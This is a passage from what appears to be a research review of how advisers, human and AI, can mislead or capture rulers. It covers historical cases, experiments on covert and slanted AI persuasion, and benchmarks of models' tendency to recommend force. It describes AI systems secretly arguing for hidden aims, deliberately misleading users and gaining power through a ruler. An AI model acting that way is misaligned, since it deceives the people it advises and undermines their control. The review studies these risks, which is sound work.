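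That raises what she stands to lose, and a ruler with more to lose picks a less competent vizier, as in the table. With a less competent vizier she makes more mistakes, which may bring on the fall she fears. She also has no reason to stop repressing, because her reputation is already as bad as it can get. Egorov and Sonin show that a country can always get stuck in this pattern. If every leader expects their successor to repress them whatever they do, they gain nothing by holding back. A milder pattern, in which losers go home and sometimes return to office, can last only under some conditions, for instance when repression does little to keep challengers away. Nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once, came close to it.

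The model also predicts that a dictator's worst decisions should come late in his reign, because he may start out with brilliant people and replace them with loyal ones as he grows afraid. The paper's footnotes contain an exception, Francisco Franco, who brought in able economic reformers in the late 1950s, about two decades after he took power in Spain.

This account concerns a ruler who chooses to be badly informed because getting good information has become too dangerous. The paper notes that her subordinates hold what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but she chose them because they were bad at their jobs. Although she depends on them, they have not captured her in the strict sense, because most of their errors benefit no one.

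### Complaints that never reached the province

Evidence about what officials hide is hard to get, because they seldom keep a record of it. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) draws on a large archive of emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture, the tier of government below the province, in south-central China. Part of the department's job was to read residents' online complaints and report them upwards. Some of its reports went to the province and others stayed inside the prefecture, so the researchers could compare what the officials knew with what they passed on.

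Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them (42 percent) to the province. It sent up 68 of the 136 complaints (50 percent) that accused the government of a county to which the prefecture's leaders had no particular ties. When at least two of the leaders had been born or had worked in the accused county, it sent up 71 of 187 (38 percent). It sent up 17 of the 78 complaints (22 percent) that accused the prefecture government itself.

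The province heard that residents of one county had accused their police chief of leading his officers in torturing suspects into confessing. Residents of another county made a similar accusation that never reached the province. They said that about ten city officers had beaten people for fun outside a building where a conference on social stability was in progress.

Accusations against the prefecture were about 21 percentage points less likely to go up, even after Pan and Chen controlled for other influences on what the department reported. To account for the chance that it sent up whatever was most important or reliable, they allowed for how common the issue was, how many people it affected, its tone, whether the writer had experienced it personally, whether the province was likely to hear of it some other way, and whose job it was to deal with it. The result for the favoured counties is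 weaker and passes only a loose statistical test. The department was also much less likely to report grievances that many people shared, and much more likely to report those with a positive tone. Only 20 of more than 600 reports described the public mood as negative, and all 20 softened the word.

The reports contained no lies, which protected the people who wrote them. The province received a steady supply of genuine complaints, and an inspector would have found nothing to correct. The head of the department owed his promotion to the prefecture's party leaders rather than the propaganda officials one level up, so he had a strong incentive to please the people he was supposed to watch. Meanwhile, most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture could not censor, where anyone in the provincial capital could have read them.

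The leak covers only one prefecture and one channel, email. Provincial leaders may have learned the rest by telephone or in person, although an official who expected that would have had less reason to hide things by email. The prefecture does look ordinary, since leaders in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures had the same kind of career incentives.

Officials falsified figures outright during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1962 to industrialise China quickly. The state took a share of each harvest, and local leaders competed to report large harvests. Suppose a village grew 100 tonnes, reported 180, and had to hand over a third of the reported amount. It would keep 40 tonnes to eat instead of 67. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later official statistics put it at 200 million. Pan and Chen cite a 2011 study by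 James Kung and Shuo Chen, which found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were likelier to falsify grain figures, and that this led to more deaths in the famine. Because these leaders acted out of ambition, a ruler who stopped frightening her officials would remove only part of the problem.

### Hawks and doves around American presidents

An American adviser who contradicts the president risks his job at worst, so the president should hear more of the truth. The choice of advisers still affects what he does. A team of political scientists collected the records of 2,685 meetings from 1947 to 1988 at which presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy. The records contain more than 100,000 remarks by 1,134 people.

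The researchers estimated how hawkish each person in the room was, meaning how readily they favoured force, using surveys that had asked Cold War foreign policy elites about the use of force. They worked out how the answers varied with party, age, education, military service and other traits, then used those patterns to estimate a score for each person. Judging hawkishness from what people said in the meetings would have been circular.

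Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence, and dovish ones more about diplomacy and the other side's interests. In a sample of 425 meetings, advisers near the hawkish end were 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than advisers near the dovish end. The expected number of hostile decisions towards adversaries was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of speakers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, though that result is shaky because there were only eight presidents.

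A president who already plans to use force may invite hawks to the meeting. The researchers controlled for the topic of each meeting and for differences between administrations. They also did a month-by-month analysis of only the senior officials who always belong to the National Security Council, regardless of who attended meetings. The United States got into more military disputes when those officials were more hawkish. This makes it unlikely that the choice of whom to invite explains the whole pattern, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

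The Cold War records show that decisions followed the advisers' leanings, as they would under epistemic capture, but contain almost nothing on whether the presidents would have decided differently with independent information. The process they describe was also fairly healthy. About a third of the presidents' remarks in the sampled meetings asked for information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings included open disagreement. The presidents presumably knew which of their advisers were hawks. The researchers expect advisers to have less influence of this kind in regimes where they fear punishment for disagreeing.

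### Advisers who could never take the throne

Many rulers also tried to protect themselves by relying on people who could not replace them. Courts in China and Byzantium employed eunuchs, castrated men who could not father heirs and were barred by custom from the throne. An emperor could give a eunuch great power without creating a rival dynasty.

Economic theory supports the idea up to a point. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a ruler's right-hand man may stage a coup. The ruler weighs the man's usefulness against how hard he would be to restrain. An inept ruler, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, recruits nobody. Most rulers recruit someone of middling ability, like Stalin's Molotov, and only a very able ruler such as Atatürk can risk appointing a very able deputy. By this logic, an adviser who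 could never take over would need no restraining, so any ruler could safely appoint the most able eunuch in the palace.

Some eunuchs became their emperors' principal ministers. Basil Lekapenos, an emperor's illegitimate son whose family had him castrated, ran much of the Byzantine government under several emperors in the tenth century. The young Basil II did not remove him until 985. In a law of 996, Basil II cancelled the grants issued in his own name while Lekapenos was in power, unless the holders brought them to him to confirm by hand. He was admitting that his seal on a document from those years did not show that he had made the decision.

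The official history of the Ming dynasty tells a similar story about Wei Zhongxian, who dominated the Chinese court in the 1620s. Wei and his circle would bring the Tianqi emperor state business while he was absorbed in carpentry, which he loved, and he would say he already knew all about it and tell them to handle it. Eunuchs had gained even more control in the late Tang dynasty, when they commanded the palace army and, from the 820s, chose most of the emperors. In 835 one of those emperors plotted with his ministers to kill them. The eunuchs found out, killed the ministers and kept the emperor on his throne.

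Even the bar on heirs could be bypassed through adoption. Cao Teng, a palace eunuch of the second century, adopted a son whose grandson deposed the last Han emperor in 220 and took the throne.

Barring a man from the throne removes only one motive for disloyalty, the wish to take it. The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model doesn't want the throne, but he betrays the ruler for payment to someone who does. A eunuch who wanted to govern could do so only through an emperor, so he had good reason to prefer one who was young, lazy or badly informed, and to keep him that way.

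These stories should be discounted somewhat, because scholar-officials wrote the Chinese histories and were the eunuchs' main competitors for the emperor's attention. Courts also employed thousands of eunuchs, most of whom swept floors and carried trays. Still, the Tang eunuchs' command of troops and Basil II's law do not depend on anyone's malice.

An AI adviser has no claim to office either, but that alone doesn't make it safe. If the system has no aims of its own and nobody has built theirs into it, the ruler doesn't need the protection this offers. If it does have aims, its lack of a claim doesn't stop it from gaining power through the ruler, as the eunuchs did through the emperor. And someone behind the system, such as a minister or the owner of the company that made it, may be able to hold office, as Cao Teng's adopted family was.

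A eunuch was in one respect safer for a ruler than an AI system, because he usually depended on that one man's favour. Wei Zhongxian fell from power and killed himself within months of the Tianqi emperor's death in 1627. A company that supplies an AI system to a government may keep the contract through several changes of ruler and sell to neighbouring governments as well, so it has less reason to care what happens to any one ruler. But an AI that only gives advice has no troops, whereas the Tang eunuchs' hold on their emperors rested on the palace army as much as on the paperwork.

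### Would an adviser without fear cure the problem?

AI seems well suited to the dictator's information problem, because it has no career or family to protect and cannot fear prison. It can also read far more than a person can. Pan and Chen mention an estimate that a person would need 2,080 hours, a full working year, to identify three years of strikes from related posts on Weibo, the Chinese social media site. A language model could do this very quickly. They also cite a finding that Weibo posts linking named officials to corruption helped predict whom the central government later charged. The province in their study could have read the websites directly instead of relying on the prefecture's reports.

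The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating all information in one place crippled the dictatorships of the twentieth century, but that AI might turn it into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI will repeat the regime's own mistakes back to it and make them look scientific. Someone has to decide which of the system's answers score well in training, and in a dictatorship the ruler's ideology will shape that choice. The data come from citizens who censor themselves and officials who falsify their figures. The state then acts on the output, and its actions produce the next round of data.

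Suppose two districts have 100 dissidents each. Last year the police distrusted the northern district, patrolled it more, and arrested 30 people there and 10 in the south. A system that learns from arrests will send three quarters of the patrols north. If arrests are proportional to patrols, next year's figures will again be 30 and 10, and the prediction will look perfect even though both districts have the same number of dissidents. Farrell and colleagues accept that this also happens in democracies, but there the people it harms can protest with some chance of success.

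Their two best Chinese cases fit the argument imperfectly. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet system for reporting disease. When the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the local authorities left the system unused, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept announcing "no new cases" until their political meetings were over. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had advertised as a triumph of big data and AI, some officials moved poor villagers into city flats to make the statistics come out right. People withheld the facts from the system or arranged them to suit it, much as the grain officials had done sixty years earlier, and no machine amplified a mistake in either case.

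The essay came out before chatbots were in wide use, and Farrell now calls its arguments "plausibility claims". He reports a more careful test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He then tested how well a system trained on such material could recognise dangerous talk. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, even in huge quantities, because people who censor themselves don't write the sentences the system needs to learn. Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

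This result supports the claim about data, since a machine cannot learn from people what they are too frightened to write. It also shows a way around the problem, which is to use data from people who are not afraid. However, the test measured how well a censor's software works, which is quite different from whether a ruler gets good advice.

The language models that rulers can now consult learn from text written in many countries, most of it by people who have never feared the ruler in question. A ruler can therefore learn things from them about economics or military history that her own universities would not print. But on matters that only her own people know, such as how much grain is in a shed or whether a battalion has fuel, the models depend on the same reports as everyone else.

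AI should therefore help most where it can get facts that have not passed through an official with something to lose, such as complaints on public websites or satellite pictures of fields. Officials will soon distort even these sources if they know the central government is monitoring them. The propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study already censored complaints of wrongdoing on the websites it controlled.

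Fear can also affect an AI system's answers through the people who build it. The engineers who train a national model have careers and families to protect, and the officials who approve it have even more to lose. If they would not dare tell the ruler that her war is going badly, they are unlikely to approve a system that gives her that answer. Although the system feels no fear, its answers will reflect theirs.

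Fearlessness also has a disadvantage. In the vizier model, the wage and the threat of punishment keep the adviser loyal. If both are zero, so is the reward needed to buy him. A plotter can't bribe a language model with a province to govern, but changing its instructions or retraining it would work just as well. To do that, he would have to bribe or frighten the people with access, who are human and can judge a plot's chances for themselves.

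Insecure rulers may still find an AI adviser hard to refuse. They have given up able ministers for fear of treason, and an able adviser that no plotter can approach would seem to replace the ministers they lost. They also have the fewest competent people left to notice when the AI is wrong.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Most of what people know about misled rulers comes from disasters. Egorov and Sonin begin with Nicholas II entering the First World War, Hitler attacking the Soviet Union, Argentina's junta invading the Falklands and Saddam Hussein invading Kuwait, cases they chose because each ended badly. We can't use such a list to estimate how often officials mislead their rulers, or how often a misled ruler stays in power. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has governed since 1949, through a famine that its own false figures made worse.

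The two archival studies avoid this problem because they include ordinary cases along with the bad ones, but neither documents capture. The Chinese officials hid their own wrongdoing and were not trying to steer the province's policy. The American advisers did influence policy, but in front of colleagues who argued back. The eunuchs and viziers are the cases of ministers steering a ruler toward their own aims, but their histories survive as stories, with no record of the times when the same arrangement worked well.

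Differences between human advisers and AI systems further limit what these cases can show about AI. Human advisers age, fall ill and want things for their children. They also compete with one another, and many of these affairs came to light through such rivalry. Wei Zhongxian's enemies denounced him while he was alive and described him after he was dead, and Basil II wanted to take power back from his minister. If an AI system misleads a ruler, no one will learn this from its logs unless someone has a motive to read them.

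## Experiments on people: how far AI advice moves beliefs and decisions

Experimenters can randomly give similar people different advice and compare the results, which historians cannot do. Most participants in these experiments are volunteers who earn a few pounds or some course credit.

### What one open conversation can do

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or as a sport. They recruited 6,923 people online and, in three of their four experiments, asked them to rate their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. The researchers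 counted only the change in ratings beyond that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions themselves and had about eight paid hours for research. Forty-three of them came back after two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

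| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| International debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of people.

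The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

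A president who limits an AI adviser to one page therefore removes much of what makes it unusually persuasive. The adviser still argues about as well as a coached international debater, and better than most ministers.

AI models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A government that changes supplier may therefore find its AI's advice harder or easier to resist.

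People give up nothing by moving a slider on a screen, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

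Other experiments found a weaker link between conversation and action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, but the conversations packed with information, which change opinions best, did less to produce action. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the amount they chose to give. The partners in that experiment acted as advisers, whereas the AI in the Save the Children test was instructed to raise money.

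The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 of their participants for their views, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is therefore a poor way to change a ruler's beliefs permanently, but it may still be enough to get a ruler to approve something irreversible, such as a military strike, before the effect fades.

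### Eight weeks of covert argument

An adviser who captured a ruler would probably do it over months, in passing, while answering other questions, rather than in one open debate, and she would never notice that he was arguing for anything. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something much closer to this. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up on its own. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

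Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an open argument.

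This experiment is the most directly relevant to slow, hidden capture, because the AI concealed its aim during ordinary use over several weeks. It suggests that such capture is harder than it sounds. If a ruler were as easy to move as the average participant, a system that covertly argued against her for eight weeks on each of 100 yes-or-no questions would change her answer to about one of them. A system that argued openly in a single conversation on each question would change about 21.

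The experiment could be a poor guide to how AI advice affects a ruler, for three reasons. First, the chatbot argued only when the policy came up. Most people have little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but a head of government does so daily, and she might hear as much argument in a week as a participant heard in two months. Second, the chatbot had to change opinions that people already held. An AI adviser that ranks incoming cables can instead influence what the ruler believes happened overnight, before she has formed any opinion about it. Third, the researchers measured views, while capture works through decisions, including those a ruler makes by approving a draft.

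### Slanted answers to people who asked

Hidden slant had a much larger effect when people wanted help with the same question on which the AI was slanted. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to chat with a language model. Without telling the participants, the team had instructed the model to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, or had left it neutral.

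In one task, participants asked the model about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and then gave their opinions. In the other, they played a city mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, got the model's comments, discussed them for at least three messages and then set the final figures.

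Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave more to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model did the reverse, cutting public safety by 6.6 points and raising education by 5.0. In both groups, one short conversation moved about 8 percent of the budget between these two pairs of programs. The difference from the neutral model was clearest for education in both groups, for veterans among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans. Some of the other shifts might be due to chance.

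Opinions moved in much the same way, including among people of the other party. On two topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral model also moved both parties towards the liberal side, and the openly liberal model moved them no further.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a ruler's work, because the participant starts with her own plan, asks for comments on it and keeps the final say. Almost half of the "mayors" asked the model for its opinion. The shoppers in Sahand Sabour's experiment were also swayed, by an adviser with a hidden instruction to push a worse product. Both groups had come for advice on the choice they were making, and Velez's participants had not. That may explain why a few messages moved them much more than eight weeks of covert argument moved Velez's participants. If so, a ruler is at more risk than the average user, because she consults an adviser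 when she has a decision to make.

There are reasons to discount the budget result. The money was imaginary, the model (GPT-3.5) is several generations old, and participants would not have to answer to the city's teachers for their choices. A newer model would presumably argue better and so move people more, but a real mayor would presumably care more about the outcome and be harder to sway.

In Fisher and colleagues' data, participants who recognised that the model was biased were swayed as much as those who did not, although people who knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. These are correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to persuade them. Some saw a card that quoted those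 instructions, including which side the chatbot would take. Disclosing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, as the economic models of advice would predict, but a captured ruler will rarely have been told the AI's aim.

People also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but the same language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in arguing with something that could not change its own mind. A president who presses her defence minister for evidence may not press an AI in the same way.

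### Who notices bad advice

A ruler might learn from experience to distrust a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on science, logic and probability that had one right answer. In the first two of their four experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers had told the AI to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or half the time for one and half for the other.

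The students adjusted their trust when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Over the four experiments, people given this feedback followed the always-right adviser 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw proof of mistakes.

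Confidence offered some protection against bad advice. The first experiment ended with a question the student felt unsure about, and 61 percent still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong all four times before. About 40 percent would have switched by chance.

Even the students who noticed that their adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. They rated the two explanations almost equally likely, although every wrong answer in the experiment was deliberate. A ruler who notices repeated bad advice may therefore blame the software's quality and order an upgrade from the same vendor, without asking who might benefit from the errors.

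Governments rarely get the kind of feedback that a quiz's answer key provides. Nobody can tell a president whether a neighbouring country would have attacked if she had not struck first. She gets better feedback on harvests, tax receipts and election results, so a slanted adviser should keep its influence longest on questions of deterrence, intelligence and other people's intentions.

AI is not dependably more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were undecided about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. People rated the version that promoted the theory as more informative and trusted AI more after talking to it.

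A later correction reversed the damage, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the conspiracy theory. That instruction would probably help a ruler less. Few true facts support a conspiracy theory, so an AI limited to accurate information has little to use. But when the evidence about a missile base is mixed, an adviser can find many true facts to support either side.

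### Officials and soldiers

Experimenters have seldom tested people who hold public authority, and have found weaker effects when they did. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkai and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they gave advice more weight when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkai and Busuioc suspect that officials had become wary after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

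In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published the best-known experiment on security decisions. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI trusted it too much. Those with none were more inclined to reject it, and those who knew the most struck a better balance between the two.

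Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference to them, but they were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The public sample ignored that information. On the easier pictures, which people could judge correctly by looking carefully, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. The cadets were less prone to this error, and the researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference.

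The cadets may also have had more reason to keep their own answers, because they were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time. The public sample was right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing on a question with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

This suggests that a ruler's resistance to AI advice depends on the subject. A president who has spent thirty years in politics will probably reject a machine's judgment about which rival is planning a challenge, but she may accept its reading of a satellite picture. Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a computer system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

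### From volunteers to rulers

The most common objection to persuasion experiments is that participants have agreed to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this is why AI can beat champion debaters in a study yet have little effect on real politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7 percent of the people it targeted replied. The objection is strong for voters, but it applies much less to a ruler who uses AI as an adviser, because she starts the conversation herself and wants an answer.

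A ruler's strong opinions should protect her somewhat. Among the students in Jones and colleagues' study, the surer people were at the start, the less often the AI changed their answer, though Democrats and Republicans in Fisher's study moved against their own parties' positions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The attempts to weaken views made people less confident for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. On this evidence, an adviser could more easily make a determined ruler hesitate than make her more determined, which would help an adviser trying to prevent action.

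This result also counts against the model of flattery's prediction that a flattering machine will harden a leader's convictions, although deliberately trying to strengthen a view differs from agreeing with it for months. Flattery does seem to matter for persuasion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it was the tactic most closely linked to an adviser's success in winning someone over to an answer. Rulers hear more flattery than students do, and it is hard to say whether that makes them immune to it or dependent on it.

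The largest difference between a ruler and a volunteer is that the ruler has staff and rivals. In nearly all these experiments, one person sits alone with one adviser, and no colleague is there to point out that the figures are wrong. Costello and colleagues' corrections show how much of the adviser's influence such a colleague could undo. Staff can do this best when the adviser argues openly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An aide can check 37 claims in a transcript in an afternoon, but she cannot check a report that never reached the president. Experiments that pair several AI advisers test part of this and are discussed with the safeguards.

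Rulers' lack of time puts them at a disadvantage. The students in the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments talked to their adviser for little more than a minute on average, which may be as long as a president gives to most items in her folder. But no experiment has yet followed people who used one slanted adviser for months to make their own decisions. Velez's participants were followed for months but did not make such decisions, and Fisher's participants made theirs in a few minutes.

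Average shifts in belief are also a poor guide to how one person will decide. Suppose a president will order a strike once her support for it reaches 50 on a scale of 100. A 13-point increase would lead her to order it if she started at 40, but not if she started at 20. An adviser who knows her level of support can focus on persuading her when she is close to 50.

Volunteers do not have to answer for their choices, either. A president whose war goes wrong will want to be able to say that she followed the best analysis available, which gives her a reason to accept a recommendation even when she doubts it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that leaders who mistake a machine's fluent text for reasoned judgement will be tempted to leave the responsibility for going to war with the machine. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and accountability could push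 the other way, since a minister who expects an inquiry has a reason to check the advice.

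## Tests of AI systems: is their advice slanted, flattering or deceptive?

In most of the experiments on people, the researchers instructed the adviser to pursue a particular aim. A ruler who buys an AI system needs to know how it behaves when nobody has given it one. Testers have looked for slant (a steady lean towards certain policies), sycophancy, and deception in pursuit of some other goal.

### Which systems recommend force

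The main test of slant in foreign policy comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention abroad, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour replies that the matter is closed. The disputed land holds valuable resources, and the first country's analysts think its army could at least match the neighbour's there. The model has to recommend that the first country either accept the treaty or quickly occupy the land to force a better deal. Jensen and colleagues varied which real countries the scenarios named, including unlikely pairs such as France and Germany, to produce 66,473 questions.

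The models gave very different advice. CSIS's online dashboard for its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* shows that when the only choices were to escalate or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45 percent. At those rates, a president facing 20 such crises would be advised to use force three or four times by Claude and nine times by Llama.

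The president can't tell from these figures which adviser is biased. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no correct answers, and suggest putting them to human experts in future for comparison. A system's bias also depends on whom it advises, because rulers differ in how readily they would fight. A hawkish president might find Llama's advice close to her own judgement and a cautious one might prefer Claude's, but the two systems can't both match what any one president would want.

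All the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this to the text the models were trained on. But these countries also differ in military strength, allies and geography, which might be good reasons to advise them differently. Testing the models with invented countries of equal strength would help to separate the two explanations.

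The models also leaned strongly towards cooperation, especially when advising the United States and Britain. CSIS treats this as a possible bias too, because great powers now compete harder than they did in the period most of the training text describes. Another analyst could consider the same tendency sensible.

All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. One model's score is a poor guide to another's, even within the same family. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that Llama 3.1 8B was among the most warlike models in the benchmark, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B was among those that tended to de-escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) described an earlier wargame in which AI systems ran the governments. GPT-3.5 was among the models most prone to escalate and its successor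 GPT-4 among the least, and the paper found no reliable pattern in when a model would turn to force. A president who trusts a vendor's reputation for caution may get a less cautious model at the next upgrade.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, the most capable then available, in simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated reasoning. The set-up of such a test can matter as much as the model. In one scenario the model leads a government whose enemy is preparing to overthrow it. The briefing warns that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders, and adds that "all options must be considered". A model that then threatens nuclear war may be following the briefing. The model also plays the ruler in wargames of this kind, so they show what it would do with power, which may differ from what it would recommend to someone else.

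### Advice that pressure can't move

Park's experiments with business decisions suggest that a ruler who tried to correct a slanted system by explaining her circumstances to it would often fail. He measured how far pressure could push a system's advice within the range of recommendations it can realistically produce, which he calls its behavioural feasible set.

One of Park's 20 scenarios concerns a food company whose tests show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop production and find the source. Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times without further information. He then added one of three kinds of pressure towards the riskier option: a duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy or a threat from competitors. In every scenario, one option matched the values vendors say they train for, such as safety over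 cost or full disclosure. He counted how often the pressure turned a majority for that option into a majority against it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it first favoured the option that fits vendors' values | How often pressure reversed its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training as an assistant | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| The same Llama after that training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 25% |
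| Claude | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two Llama rows show the effect of the training, because everything else about the model stayed the same. The comparison is less clean for GPT and Claude, because Park had no versions of them without that training and used their makers' smaller, cheaper models.

In 59 of Claude's 60 combinations of scenario and pressure, all 50 answers matched the original advice. A ruler who asked such a system the same question 50 times and got the same answer each time might wrongly take this as a sign that the evidence was clear, when she would have got the same answer from rather different evidence.

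How often a system reverses its advice under pressure depends on the subject and the vendor. The two commercial models, GPT and Claude, never reversed their advice on honesty or physical safety. When the decision affected the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT's advice in 78 percent of cases and Claude's in 11 percent. If two governments described the same dilemma to different systems, one system might change its advice under pressure and the other might not.

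A firm system gives a ruler some protection from an aide who wants a strike and describes the situation in alarming words. But real emergencies are also described in alarming words, and a system that can't be swayed by them will be slow to respond to a real emergency.

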